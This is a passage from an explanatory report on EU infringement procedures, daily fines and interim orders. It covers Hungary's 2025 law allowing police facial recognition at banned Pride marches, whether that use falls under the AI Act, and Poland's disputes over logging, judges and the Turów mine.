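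Belgium then adopted some of the missing rules, and the Commission lowered its proposed penalty to about €6,071 a day. On 8 July 2019 the Court imposed €5,000 a day. Belgium reported full compliance 106 days later, almost four years after the directive's deadline.

The Commission could seek a penalty at the first referral in this case because Belgium had failed to report the laws implementing a directive. The treaty allows this only for that type of breach, so it does not cover a state that misapplies the GDPR or the AI Act, which are regulations. A government that runs an unlawful AI system would normally have to lose in court once and then disobey the judgment before the Court could fine it for the breach. The main exception is a fine for disobeying an interim measure.

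A sanction can also come after the breach has ended, when it can only deter future delays. Romania reported its rules implementing an anti-money-laundering directive in July 2019, about two years late. A year later the Court ordered it to pay a lump sum of €3 million. The Commission's method had produced a figure of roughly €4.5 million.

Sanctions often work, but slowly. By the end of 2023, 31 of the 47 sanctioned cases had ended in compliance. States had paid €258.9 million in the closed cases and €1,406.8 million in those still open, of which Italy had paid about €1,019 million. One Italian case concerns illegal employment subsidies that the government failed to recover from companies. The Court first ruled against Italy in 2004 and imposed a sanction in 2011, and the case was still open at the end of 2023.

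The auditors concluded that such cases raise doubts about whether the sanctions deter governments. All 13 cases in which states had paid for more than three years concerned the environment or competition, so they are weak evidence of how a government would respond to a daily fine over software.

### The whole procedure

The Commission's targets allow at most six and a half years: two years to check a national law against a directive, three years from the first letter to the referral, and 18 months from the judgment to the second referral. If a case starts with a complaint, the first stage is limited to one year instead of two, which reduces the total to five and a half years.

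Neither total includes the Court's own time. Two cases at 20 months each add 3.3 years, so a complaint could take almost nine years to produce a fine even if the Commission met every target. The actual averages in 2023 were longer still:

| Stage | Who decides | Target | Average in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to first letter or closure | Commission | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| First letter to referral or closure | Commission | 3 years | 3.3 years |
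| First case at the Court | Court of Justice | None | 1.7 years |
| Judgment to second referral or closure | Commission | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Second case at the Court | Court of Justice | None | 1.7 years |

These averages add up to about 12 years, but very few cases go through every stage. EU Pilot has no separate entry because the time from complaint to letter already includes any EU Pilot dialogue. The total is only a rough guide to the longest cases, since each average describes a different group of cases and the 2023 figures include many old files.

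For the 13 complaints the auditors followed, the median time from complaint to closure was 5.3 years, counting the one case still open. The closed cases took between 2.1 and 10.7 years. A government that wants to keep an unlawful AI system can therefore run it for years before it risks a fine, unless the Court orders interim measures.

### The Commission's reply to the auditors

The Commission accepted nine of the auditors' ten recommendations. It agreed to look for bottlenecks in its handling of cases, to set criteria for extending EU Pilot dialogues beyond nine months, and to review whether its method for proposing sanctions deters states enough. It refused to report each year on how well it meets its public targets.

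In its replies, published with the European Court of Auditors' audit, the Commission argued that speed is only one measure of good enforcement. A case has to hold up in court, the government must have a fair chance to answer, and the facts or the law may change during the procedure. The Commission also said that dialogue is often the most effective way to obtain compliance. It warned that public reporting on numerical targets could lead its staff to put speed before thoroughness.

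The argument for care is partly convincing, because if the Commission takes a weak case to the Court and loses, the practice continues and the government can cite the judgment in its defence. But it does not explain why the departments took 64 weeks to assess replies that governments had written in nine weeks, or why the delays depended so little on workload.

The Commission also objected that the targets were "designed for a purely internal use". That is true of the nine-month target for EU Pilot and the three-year target for referrals, but the auditors list the targets for complaints, late implementing laws and second referrals as public, and their recommendation covered only public targets. The Commission added that it already publishes how long its cases take. According to the auditors, its annual reports included these times for infringement cases and EU Pilot dialogues only until 2022.

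### The record since the audit

The Commission has since opened more cases. It launched 874 infringement procedures between August 2025 and July 2026 and closed 499 after the states had acted, according to its latest annual report, as covered in The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026). It now has close to 2,000 open cases. If it keeps opening cases much faster than it closes them, the average wait is likely to grow.

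Bonini reports almost equal numbers for calendar year 2025, with 552 new cases and 554 closures. The two periods overlap by five months, so much of the difference must come from the first seven months of 2026.

The Commission is also returning to informal talks. It started 332 "pre-infringement dialogues" in the year to July 2026 and resolved 74 per cent, the same share as the auditors found for EU Pilot. EU Pilot had long delays despite that success rate, so the rate does not show whether the talks have become faster.

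On 3 December 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on her own initiative into how the Commission handles infringement complaints (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission's handling of infringement complaints*, 2026).

The European Commission has promised faster enforcement. One idea in its *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) is to do part of this work before a national law is adopted. In some areas, governments would have to send the Commission their draft laws for a binding assessment of whether they comply with EU law. The Commission has said only that it will consider such a rule when it drafts new EU legislation. If such a rule had covered Hungary's facial recognition bill, the government would have had to submit the bill to the Commission before parliament adopted it.

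## Facial recognition at Hungarian Pride marches

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the police use facial recognition on people at banned marches. It also made a 2021 law the basis for banning Pride marches, the annual demonstrations for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) rights. The 2021 law restricted what children could see about homosexuality and gender transition, and the Commission was already suing Hungary over it. That case reached a judgment, but the Commission does not appear to have opened one over facial recognition.

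### Five years of proceedings over the 2021 law

Parliament adopted the law in June 2021, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. It banned or limited material that portrayed or promoted homosexuality or gender transition to under-18s, in schools, advertising and the media. The government called this child protection. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the law also discouraged teachers, journalists and campaign groups from discussing these subjects openly.

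| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2021 | Parliament adopts the law | – |
| 8 July 2021 | The law takes effect | 23 days |
| 15 July 2021 | Commission sends a letter of formal notice | 7 days |
| 2 December 2021 | Commission issues a reasoned opinion | 4.6 months |
| 15 July 2022 | Commission decides to refer Hungary to the Court | 7.4 months |
| 19 December 2022 | Commission files the case, C-769/22 | 5.2 months |
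| 5 June 2025 | Advocate General gives her opinion | 29.5 months |
| 21 April 2026 | Court gives judgment | 10.5 months |
| 13 October 2026 | Parliament votes to repeal the restrictions | 5.7 months |

The Commission moved quickly by its own standards. It sent the first letter a week after the law took effect and filed the case 17 months later, well within its three-year target. The Court then took 40 months, about twice its recent average for direct actions. The whole sequence lasted almost 64 months, 63 per cent of it before the Court.

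The Advocate General, Tamara Ćapeta, had supported the Commission on every ground in June 2025. An Advocate General's opinion advises the judges but is not binding, so Hungary could go on applying the law. Orbán's government extended the 2021 restrictions to public assemblies during the 40 months the case was before the Court.

### What the Court held

The Court sat as the Full Court, its largest formation. It ruled that the law broke EU rules on services, the GDPR, and the Charter's guarantees of human dignity, non-discrimination, and freedom of expression and information, according to *Hungary*, Wahl's (2026) chronology of the country's rule-of-law disputes.

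The Court also found a separate breach of Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the values on which the EU is founded, including equality, the rule of law and respect for human rights. It had never before found a member state in breach of Article 2 itself. It called the Hungarian rules "a coordinated series of discriminatory measures" against transgender and non-heterosexual people. But it set a high threshold for future cases. A breach of Article 2 must be "manifest and particularly serious", and incompatible with the EU's identity as the common legal order of a pluralist society.

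Until then, the main procedure for defending these values was political. Under Article 7 of the same treaty, the governments of the other member states can determine that a country is at clear risk of seriously breaching them. The European Parliament triggered this procedure against Hungary in 2018. *Hungary*, an earlier instalment of the chronology, records that the governments held their ninth hearing in October 2025 (Wahl, 2025). They had still not made a decision. The infringement procedure took almost five years from the first letter to the judgment, but it did produce a binding result.

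The Article 2 finding probably made little difference to the 2021 law, because Hungary would have had to change it anyway to end the other breaches. The finding matters more for later cases, but how much is uncertain. The Court made it alongside findings of several breaches of ordinary EU law, so it is unclear whether the Commission could win a case on Article 2 alone.

The judgment does not deal with facial recognition. The Commission filed the case more than two years before parliament passed the 2025 law and never asked the Court about police cameras.

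### What the 2025 law added

The law of 18 March 2025 took effect on 15 April. It added Section 13/A to the Assembly Act, under which the police must ban any assembly that breaks the 2021 content rule or displays a substantial element of the prohibited content. People who attend a banned assembly commit a petty offence, a breach less serious than a crime, and risk a fine of up to €500. Organisers risk up to a year in prison. On 14 April parliament also amended the constitution to place children's rights above every other right except the right to life.

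In their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), written for a United Nations expert, the Hungarian rights groups Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee describe how police powers to use facial recognition grew. The police have been able to use the technology in criminal investigations since 2015. In 2024 parliament extended its use to petty offences punishable with imprisonment, which did not include offences at demonstrations. The 2025 law extended it to all petty offences, including jaywalking. Anyone who covers their face at a demonstration to avoid recognition commits a crime, again punishable by up to a year in prison.

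### How the police match a face

In *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2025), Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, who work for European and Hungarian rights organisations, reconstructed the procedure from the text of the legislation. The police had not confirmed their account at the time of writing.

Hungarian police film almost all demonstrations. At large ones they may also use drones, camera vehicles and footage from street cameras. To identify someone, an officer opens a petty offence procedure, which can be done on the spot, and then sends a still image from the footage directly to the national facial recognition system. The software converts the face into a biometric template and compares it with a register of templates made from official photographs, including those on identity cards, passports and driving licences. It sends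 back codes for the five closest matches, and the police decide which may be the suspect.

The register therefore covers ordinary citizens as well as people with a criminal record. The automatic procedure also lacks a safeguard found in the alternative procedure, where trained experts compare the images. Instead, the police officer looking for a suspect chooses from five candidates, at least four of whom will normally be the wrong person.

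Nobody outside the authorities knows how often the system makes mistakes. Between March and July 2025, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the authorities for the software's name, accuracy, speed and capacity, but they refused to disclose any of it. The police said they did not collect statistics on wrong identifications. When the organisation asked how they would handle thousands of identified demonstrators at once, they replied only that the law allows them to merge related cases. In July 2025, the organisation complained about the refusals to the Hungarian data protection authority.

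### Why it matters whether the matching is real-time

The AI Act's ban on remote biometric identification by the police covers only real-time use. If the police run the same software on the footage a week later, the Act treats it as high-risk but does not ban it. The ban took effect in February 2025, before Hungary's parliament passed the law, but the penalties for violating the ban did not start until August.

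Simon and her colleagues argue that the Hungarian system counts as real-time. The Act's definition includes identification after "limited short delays". The Commission's guidelines treat identification as real-time unless the delay is long enough that the person has probably left the scene. A Pride march lasts for hours, and an officer with a direct connection to the system could receive five possible matches while the person is still marching.

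A reasonable counterargument is that the system analyses still images one at a time, and only after the police have opened a procedure, rather than scanning a whole crowd continuously. The law allows the police to search quickly but doesn't require it, so they could wait until the march is over. Whether they break the AI Act's prohibition may therefore depend on how soon after filming a face they match it. Knowing the system's processing speed would help to answer that question, but the authorities refused to disclose it.

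Simon and colleagues also have to show that the police use the system for "law enforcement", which the AI Act defines by reference to criminal offences. Hungary classes attendance at a banned march as a petty offence. The NGOs reply that the Court of Justice considers an offence's nature and penalty as well as its name in national law, and that otherwise a government could avoid the prohibition by relabelling crimes. They find none of the exceptions relevant, since these cover purposes such as searching for specific victims, preventing imminent threats and investigating serious crimes.

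The Commission could have brought a simpler case under data protection law. The directive on police use of personal data allows the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, whether they do it live or afterwards, so the Commission would not have had to establish first how fast they match faces. It would be hard to argue that using biometric data to identify a jaywalker is strictly necessary.

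### The marches in Budapest and Pécs

The national courts worked far faster than the Court of Justice, but the police could simply issue new bans. In May 2025 a group of civil society organisations notified the police of a march for LGBT equality. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* sets out what followed:

| Police ban | Ruling by the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
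| 26 May | 31 May | 5 | Court overturns the ban, too late for the organisers to hold the march on 1 June |
| 3 June | 11 June | 8 | Court overturns the ban on the new date, 28 June |
| 13 June | 20 June | 7 | Court upholds a third ban |
| 21 June | 27 June | 6 | Court overturns the ban on a march against the earlier ruling, and the police ban it again the next day |

The organisers won three of these four rulings but did not obtain usable permission to march. Each time the Kúria overturned a ban, it sent the matter back to the police for a new decision. The police did accept the march on 1 June, but only hours before it was due to begin.

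Budapest Pride took place on 28 June 2025, 74 days after the law took effect. The police had banned it, but the mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event to which the Assembly Act did not apply. Estimates of the crowd range from 100,000 to 400,000, compared with 35,000 the year before. The threat of identification did not keep most people away, though turnout does not measure how many others stayed at home. On 4 October, 10,000 people marched in the southern city of Pécs, despite a police ban that the Kúria had upheld.

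Observers saw facial recognition vans at both marches, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. This is evidence that the police had the equipment there, but not that they matched anyone's face. After the Budapest march, the police announced that they would not start petty offence procedures against participants. The law requires such a procedure before the police can use facial recognition for a petty offence, so they would have had no basis for identifying people merely for attending. The number of people they identified is unknown and may be zero.

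The authorities did pursue the organisers, whom they could identify without any software. Prosecutors charged Karácsony on 28 January 2026 and Géza Buzás-Hábel, who organised the march in Pécs, on 9 February. In both cases they asked for a fine without a trial. The courts suspended the cases in March and asked Hungary's Constitutional Court whether the rules were clear enough and compatible with EU and international law. Buzás-Hábel and four NGOs had complained to the European Court of Human Rights in January.

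### The Commission's response

The Commission reacted to the law within days. Heise online's *Pride parades* reports that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it would not hesitate to act. Regnier added that a breach of the AI Act depended on whether the police matched faces live or afterwards, but that data protection law applied either way. The Commission said it would examine the plans. Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, denied that there was anything to object to. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* quotes him as saying, "There is no such thing in Hungary as a Pride ban." The police banned the Budapest march that June.

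More than 40 organisations signed an open letter asking the Commission to investigate, and campaigners also called for interim measures. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that the Commission had not responded. On 30 September 2025, four days before the march in Pécs, three groups repeated the request in ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025). They wanted a fast-tracked infringement procedure and, once the case reached the Court, an order preventing Hungary from using the new laws until judgment.

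Four days was too short to bring a new case and obtain interim measures. The Court can order such measures only in a case already before it, and a new case would first have had to go through the earlier steps. But the case on the 2021 law was already at the Court, so the Commission could have asked it to suspend the content rule on which the Pride ban depended without starting a new procedure. The judges might have refused, especially as the rule had been in force for almost four years. A suspension would also have left the facial recognition powers in place, because they apply to every petty offence.

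No case on facial recognition seems to have followed. About a year after parliament passed the law, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged". Wahl's chronologies, which run to August 2026, include an infringement procedure opened by the Commission in December 2025 over Hungarian media rules, but none over facial recognition. The chronologies are selective and could have left out a case, but the organisations that asked for one would have had good reason to announce it.

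Even starting a case promptly would not have protected the marchers. If the Commission had sent a letter a month after parliament passed the 2025 law, and the case had taken as long as the one on the 2021 law, the judgment would have come in January 2030, after five more Pride marches in Budapest.

### The judgment or the election

Orbán lost the parliamentary election on 12 April 2026, nine days before the judgment. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, and Magyar took office on 9 May. Almost all the apparent compliance came after both the election and the judgment, so the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

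| Date | Event | Days since the 2025 law took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2026 | Budapest police ban a silent demonstration for transgender visibility | 330 |
| 12 April 2026 | Orbán loses the election | 362 |
| 21 April 2026 | Court of Justice rules on the 2021 law | 371 |
| 9 May 2026 | Magyar takes office | 389 |
| 4 June 2026 | Prosecutors drop the charges against both organisers | 415 |
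| 27 June 2026 | Budapest Pride takes place without a ban | 438 |
| 13 October 2026 | Parliament repeals the restrictions in the 2021 law | 546 |

The election seems to be the main reason the police did not ban Pride in 2026. *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”* (Vatai, 2026) reports that Budapest's police chief said in late May that the force had found no reason to ban the march, although the Assembly Act had not changed since the previous year. In *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026), Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, says he suspects that Orbán ordered the 2025 ban and that there was none in 2026 because the government had changed. This is an informed guess, and the police could also have concluded from the judgment that they could no longer rely on the 2021 rule.

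The withdrawal of the charges is the best evidence that the judgment had an effect of its own. ma.hu's *Ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergellyel szemben a Budapest Pride szervezése miatti ügyben* (2026) reports that the Budapest prosecutors cited the judgment as their reason. Prosecutors in Pécs gave the same reason. This is not conclusive, because prosecutors may prefer to cite a court rather than a change in political mood. But the ruling gave them a legal ground for dropping charges they had filed only months earlier. The two criminal courts had raised doubts about the law even before the election, and they might have ended the cases without the ruling or the election.

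Both causes probably contributed to the repeal. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), Magyar said that the repeal would bring Hungary into line with EU rules, while Orbán's party, Fidesz, accused the government of weakening the law under EU pressure. Both sides agreed that the EU mattered, although each had a political reason to say so. The judgment obliged Hungary to change the law, and the EU was also withholding billions of euros. But the bill passed by 139 votes to 51, and it seems unlikely that it could have won 139 votes in the previous parliament.

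Orbán's record makes it unlikely that he would have complied as quickly. His government had kept the law through the formal notice, the reasoned opinion, the referral and the Advocate General's opinion, and had extended it while the case was pending. This fits the research on infringement cases, in which governments resist longest when a breach brings them political support. Still, nobody can know how he would have responded to the judgment, or to the daily fines that could have followed a second case. The Commission's procedure produced a binding ruling that a willing government could act on, but the case gives no evidence that the procedure could have made an unwilling one comply.

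### What remains of the facial recognition powers

In June 2026, the police could still use facial recognition for every petty offence. That month, six organisations asked the new government to repeal the assembly ban and the extension of facial recognition, as HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports. They also proposed a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology.

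It is unclear whether parliament has changed the facial recognition powers since. The October amendment replaced the child protection rules' ban on portraying or promoting sexual and gender diversity with a general protection against material that can seriously harm a child's development. Because Section 13/A of the Assembly Act refers to those rules, the amendment may have removed most of the basis for banning Pride, even if the section has not been repealed. The facial recognition powers are not linked to the 2021 law in this way, so they would remain in force until parliament repealed them separately. Activists welcomed the October vote but called for changes to other laws from the Orbán years (Thorpe, 2026, *The Hungarian parliament scraps Orbán’s anti-LGBTQ measures*).

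## Interim orders, daily fines and withheld funds against states

The Court of Justice takes about 20 months to decide an infringement case, but it can take only days or weeks to order a state to suspend a law or stop an activity while the case is pending. The Commission does not seem to have asked for such an order over Hungary's Pride and facial recognition laws. Most of the evidence on how these orders work comes from Poland. Between 2017 and 2021 the Court ordered the Polish government to stop logging in a protected forest, retiring Supreme Court judges early, disciplining judges through a new chamber, and mining lignite near the Czech border. The retirement dispute was the only one in which Poland reversed its policy within about a month.

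### The test for an interim order

Article 279 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Court of Justice of the European Union to order any interim measure it considers necessary in a case before it. The applicant must show an arguable case, urgency and a favourable balance of interests, and the application fails if any one of these is missing. The Court's *Order of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 8 April 2020* (2020), on the chamber for disciplining Polish judges, sets out the test in detail.

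An arguable case is fairly easy to show. At least one of the applicant's legal arguments must appear, at first sight, "not unfounded". An argument meets that test if it raises a difficult legal question that needs a full examination. The applicant can rely on its best argument alone. In 2020 the Commission relied on one of the several complaints in its main case, and the Court rejected Poland's objection that the Commission had to establish the others too.

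Urgency means that the applicant would suffer serious and irreparable harm if it had to wait for the judgment. The judges assess this harm on the assumption that the applicant will win. The harm must be sufficiently probable, but it doesn't have to be certain. When the Commission applies, it can rely on harm to the EU's legal order. In 2020 the Court held that the "mere prospect" of proceedings before a body that might not be independent could affect judges' own independence, however few proceedings there had been. The Commission could similarly argue that the threat of facial recognition deters people from protesting even before the police have matched any faces. The Court might not accept the comparison, because it treats independent courts as essential to every other right in EU law.

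To balance the interests, the judges compare the results of two possible mistakes. One is refusing the order when the Commission later wins, so they ask whether repealing the law would undo the damage. The other is granting it when the Commission later loses, so they ask whether the suspension would have defeated the law's purpose. In the Polish case, a mistaken suspension would have postponed some disciplinary hearings. For facial recognition, the balance may depend on whether the police can keep the footage. If they can, they may be able to search it after the suspension ends, but nobody can undo an identification already made.

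Poland also argued that the matter could not be urgent, since the Commission had applied for an interim order three months after filing its main case. The Court disagreed, finding that the Commission had reasonably waited for a related judgment and noting that the Commission had been raising the same concerns since 2017. A late application therefore does not necessarily fail, but the disputed practice continues while the Commission waits.

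### Why the main case comes first

An interim order protects the effect of a future judgment, so it requires a case that can lead to a judgment. The Commission must first send the state a letter of formal notice and a reasoned opinion. It can then apply for the order when it files its lawsuit, or later.

These steps can take much less time than they usually do. In the first case on the Disciplinary Chamber, the Commission sued 205 days after sending its letter, and Poland had about two months to answer each document. In the case on judges' retirement, the Commission sent its letter on 2 July 2018 and sued 92 days later. The Court issued its first interim order 17 days after that, 109 days after the letter. At that pace, a letter sent on the day Hungary passed its facial recognition law would have led to an order one week after Budapest Pride and three months before the march in Pécs.

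The Court can also issue a provisional order before the government has responded to the application, and later replace it with a fuller one. It did this in the cases on logging and on judges' retirement, where the first orders took 7 and 17 days. In the other cases, the first order took 76 to 104 days.

| Case | Application | First order | Days to order | What happened after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
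| Białowieża forest (C-441/17 R) | 20 July 2017 | 27 July 2017 | 7 | Logging continued for at least 46 days |
| Supreme Court retirement (C-619/18 R) | 2 October 2018 | 19 October 2018 | 17 | Parliament voted to reverse the law after 33 days |
| Disciplinary Chamber, first case (C-791/19 R) | 23 January 2020 | 8 April 2020 | 76 | Dispute continued in a second case |
| Disciplinary Chamber, second case (C-204/21 R) | 1 April 2021 | 14 July 2021 | 104 | Partial compliance after 366 days |
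| Turów mine (C-121/21 R) | February 2021 | 21 May 2021 | 83 | Mining never stopped; settlement after 258 days |

### Logging in the Białowieża forest

The Polish authorities planned to cut about 180,000 cubic metres of wood in Białowieża, a forest protected under EU nature law. They said they needed to protect visitors from falling trees and branches. The Commission applied for an interim order on 20 July 2017 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Order of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 20 November 2017*, 2017). A week later, the Court's Vice-President, who normally decides such applications, told Poland to stop cutting.

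Poland kept logging. At a hearing on 11 September, 46 days after the order, the Commission told the judges that the government was ignoring it and suggested a fine. The treaty explicitly provides for penalty payments only after a judgment. On 20 November the Court held that Article 279 also allowed them for disobeying an interim order, because an interim order that a state could ignore would not protect the final judgment. It told Poland to stop logging except where public safety strictly required it, and threatened a penalty of at least €100,000 a day. Daniel Sarmiento, writing in Verfassungsblog's *Provisional (And Extraordinary) Measures in the Name of the Rule of Law* (2017), found the reasoning convincing and praised the decision to threaten a fine before imposing one.

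The threat of a fine may have worked. The Court never imposed one and gave its final judgment on 17 April 2018, about nine months after the application, according to European Sources Online's *Case C-441/17*. But it is unclear exactly when the logging stopped, so the full enforcement delay is uncertain. The first order alone clearly failed to stop the logging, and the authorities could not restore the trees they felled after it.

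### Early retirement of Supreme Court judges

On 3 April 2018 a new law lowered the retirement age of Polish Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, including for judges already in office. Courthouse News (2018) reports that it forced out 27 of the court's 73 judges. Opponents saw this as a purge, while the governing party, Law and Justice (PiS), said it was making the courts more efficient.

The Commission's case reached the Court on 2 October, and the Vice-President suspended Poland's law on Supreme Court judges on 19 October, according to Wahl (2019), in *CJEU Stops Application of New Polish Law on Supreme Court Judges*. The order applied retroactively, so the judges were supposed to return to work. Poland's parliament voted to reverse the law on 21 November. President Andrzej Duda had until midnight on 17 December to sign the bill, according to AFP's *EU court orders Poland to suspend Supreme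 Court retirements* (2018). The Court confirmed its interim order that day.

The final judgment, on 24 June 2019, found the retirement rules unlawful. Without the interim order, the judges could have waited another eight months for a ruling, and longer for it to take effect if the government had been slow to obey.

The Court had not fined Poland in this case, though the logging case a year earlier had shown that it could. bne IntelliNews' *EU court stuns Poland's PiS with order to suspend ejection of judges* reports that the order also came in the last days of an election campaign. The government may have wanted to avoid a long public fight with the EU, but the timing alone does not prove it.

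### The Disciplinary Chamber

The same 2018 law created a Disciplinary Chamber inside the Supreme Court, with power to punish judges across the country. Only newly appointed judges nominated by the National Council of the Judiciary could sit in it. After the government's reforms, 23 of that council's 25 members came from political bodies or owed their seats to them. The Commission brought two cases, and the dispute ended more than five years after the law took effect.

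| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2018 | The law creating the Chamber takes effect | – |
| 3 April 2019 | Commission sends a letter of formal notice | 365 |
| 25 October 2019 | Commission files the first case | 205 |
| 23 January 2020 | Commission applies for interim measures | 90 |
| 8 April 2020 | Court suspends the Chamber's disciplinary work on judges | 76 |
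| 1 April 2021 | Commission files the second case and applies for interim measures | 358 |
| 14 July 2021 | Court orders wider interim measures | 104 |
| 7 September 2021 | Commission asks for a penalty | 55 |
| 27 October 2021 | Court imposes €1 million a day | 50 |
| 15 July 2022 | Poland's amending law takes effect | 261 |
| 21 April 2023 | Court halves the penalty | 280 |
| 5 June 2023 | Court gives judgment in the second case | 45 |

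The Commission could have applied for the first interim order when it filed its case in October 2019, but it chose to wait for the Court to answer questions from Polish judges about the Disciplinary Chamber's independence. The Court ruled on 19 November, and on 5 December another chamber of Poland's Supreme Court relied on that ruling to hold that the Disciplinary Chamber was not an independent tribunal. The Disciplinary Chamber's president announced that it would continue working.

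In *Protecting Polish Judges from the Ruling Party's "Star Chamber"* (Verfassungsblog, 2020), law professor Laurent Pech argued that the wait exposed Polish judges to further months of harassment. One judge was suspended and given a 40 per cent pay cut for trying to apply the November ruling. Pech also could not understand why the Commission had not requested a provisional order before Poland was heard, as it had in the case over judges' retirement, or a penalty in case Poland disobeyed. The Commission had only reserved the right to request a penalty later.

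The April 2020 order was also narrow, covering only disciplinary cases against judges. Pech asked the next day how long it would be before the authorities turned to criminal proceedings instead. In the second case, the Commission had to ask the Court to suspend the Chamber's decisions authorising the prosecution or arrest of judges. The Court suspended them in July 2021, along with parts of a December 2019 law that had tightened control over judges.

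Poland asked the Court of Justice to cancel the July order, but the Court refused. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that the Court of Justice had no power to issue interim orders about the organisation of Polish courts. The Court of Justice replied that a national ruling could not change a state's duties under EU law. The daily fine of €1 million began on 3 November 2021, so Poland could disobey the July order for 112 days without being fined.

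Poland then replaced the Disciplinary Chamber with a Chamber of Professional Responsibility, under a law that took effect on 15 July 2022. The Commission considered this progress but not full compliance. The Court's Vice-President agreed in April 2023, finding that Poland had carried out the July 2021 order "to a significant degree", and halved the daily penalty. Six weeks later the Court ruled for the Commission, which ended the interim measures after 691 days in which Poland had never fully complied with them.

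### The Turów mine

In February 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland for extending the licence of the Turów lignite mine, close to the Czech and German borders, by six years without an environmental impact assessment. Article 259 of the treaty allows member states to sue each other, but they rarely do. On 21 May the Vice-President of the Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining at Turów immediately, because continued extraction could irreparably harm the environment and human health.

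Poland kept the mine open. On 20 September, 122 days after the order, the Vice-President imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day, the first the Court had actually imposed on a state for disobeying an interim order. Mining continued despite the penalty. The two governments settled on 3 February 2022, the same day an Advocate General advised the Court to find that Poland had broken EU law. Poland agreed to pay €45 million, build an underground barrier to protect groundwater, and fund local environmental projects, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court rejects Poland's complaint over unpaid coal mine fines* (2024).

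The Czech Republic therefore gained something, and the growing fine may have helped it to bargain. But the interim order failed to stop the practice, and the case ended without a judgment on whether the mine's extension was lawful.

Robert Grzeszczak argues in Verfassungsblog's *Poland Tests EU Law Again* (2026) that one judge should not have made both decisions alone, especially as the treaties allow no appeal. Poland had asked for a larger panel, but the Vice-President refused. The procedure was not especially fast either, as the two orders took 83 and 105 days, while panels of the European Court of Human Rights have granted interim measures in disputes between states within one day. Grzeszczak also thinks the first order gave too little explanation of why the whole mine had to stop. The Vice-President had mostly dismissed Poland's objections as unsubstantiated or financial. Grzeszczak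 says that none of this excuses Poland's disobedience. Better reasons might still have made the order harder to attack.

### Whether the fines remained due

Poland did not pay either fine, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds it owed Poland. For Turów it took about €68.5 million, or €500,000 a day for 137 days. Poland sued to recover this money, arguing that the settlement had cancelled the fine from the beginning.

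The General Court, which hears such cases first, rejected this in May 2024. Advocate General Juliane Kokott supported Poland's view in July 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Kokott*, 2025), but the Court of Justice disagreed and dismissed Poland's appeal in January 2026. It held that a judge can reduce or lift a daily fine only for the future, and that the parties cannot erase it by agreement (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal*, 2026). The Court reasoned that the fine protects the general interest in applying EU law, not just the interests of the state that asked for it.

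This rule seems better for deterrence. If settling erased the debt, a government could ignore an order for as long as the practice was useful and then pay the other side to settle. One can still object, as Poland did, that the fine becomes a punishment once the dispute is over. The Court answered that the fine remains preventive because it makes interim orders credible.

In May 2026 Poland sued the EU for €68.6 million in damages, claiming that the Turów orders themselves were unlawful. It will have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of law, which is difficult.

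The fine over the Disciplinary Chamber was much larger. The daily rates and dates in the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025) give the following totals, before interest:

| Period | Daily penalty | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2021 to 14 July 2022 | €1 million | 254 | €254 million |
| 15 July 2022 to 20 April 2023 | €1 million | 280 | €280 million |
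| 21 April to 4 June 2023 | €0.5 million | 45 | €22.5 million |
| Whole period | | 579 | €556.5 million |

Poland challenged about €320.2 million in deductions, including interest, for the period after its new law took effect, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025). Poland argued that it owed nothing for this period or, failing that, only half of the €1 million daily fine, because it had already made the changes that later led the Court to halve the fine.

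The General Court rejected both arguments in February 2025. It held that the Commission must collect the full amount until the state fully complies or a judge changes the penalty, and cannot reduce it for partial compliance. Poland could have asked for a reduction as soon as its law took effect, but waited 238 days. If it had asked immediately and the Court had halved the fine in 42 days, as it later did, Poland would have saved €119 million.

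Poland appealed, and the Court of Justice heard the case on 8 September 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Hearing*). The Court does not appear to have ruled yet. So far the courts have made these fines hard for states to avoid, but the Turów appeal ended almost four years after the settlement, too late to influence what Poland did about the mine.

### Money withheld from the EU budget

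The EU can also put pressure on a government by withholding EU funds. Under the conditionality regulation, which has applied since January 2021, the governments in the Council can suspend payments to a state that breaches the rule of law. They decide by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, so one friendly government cannot block the decision. The breach must affect, or seriously risk affecting, the EU's budget or financial interests in a sufficiently direct way. Corruption in public contracts can meet this condition, but an unlawful police camera system normally would not unless EU money had paid for it.

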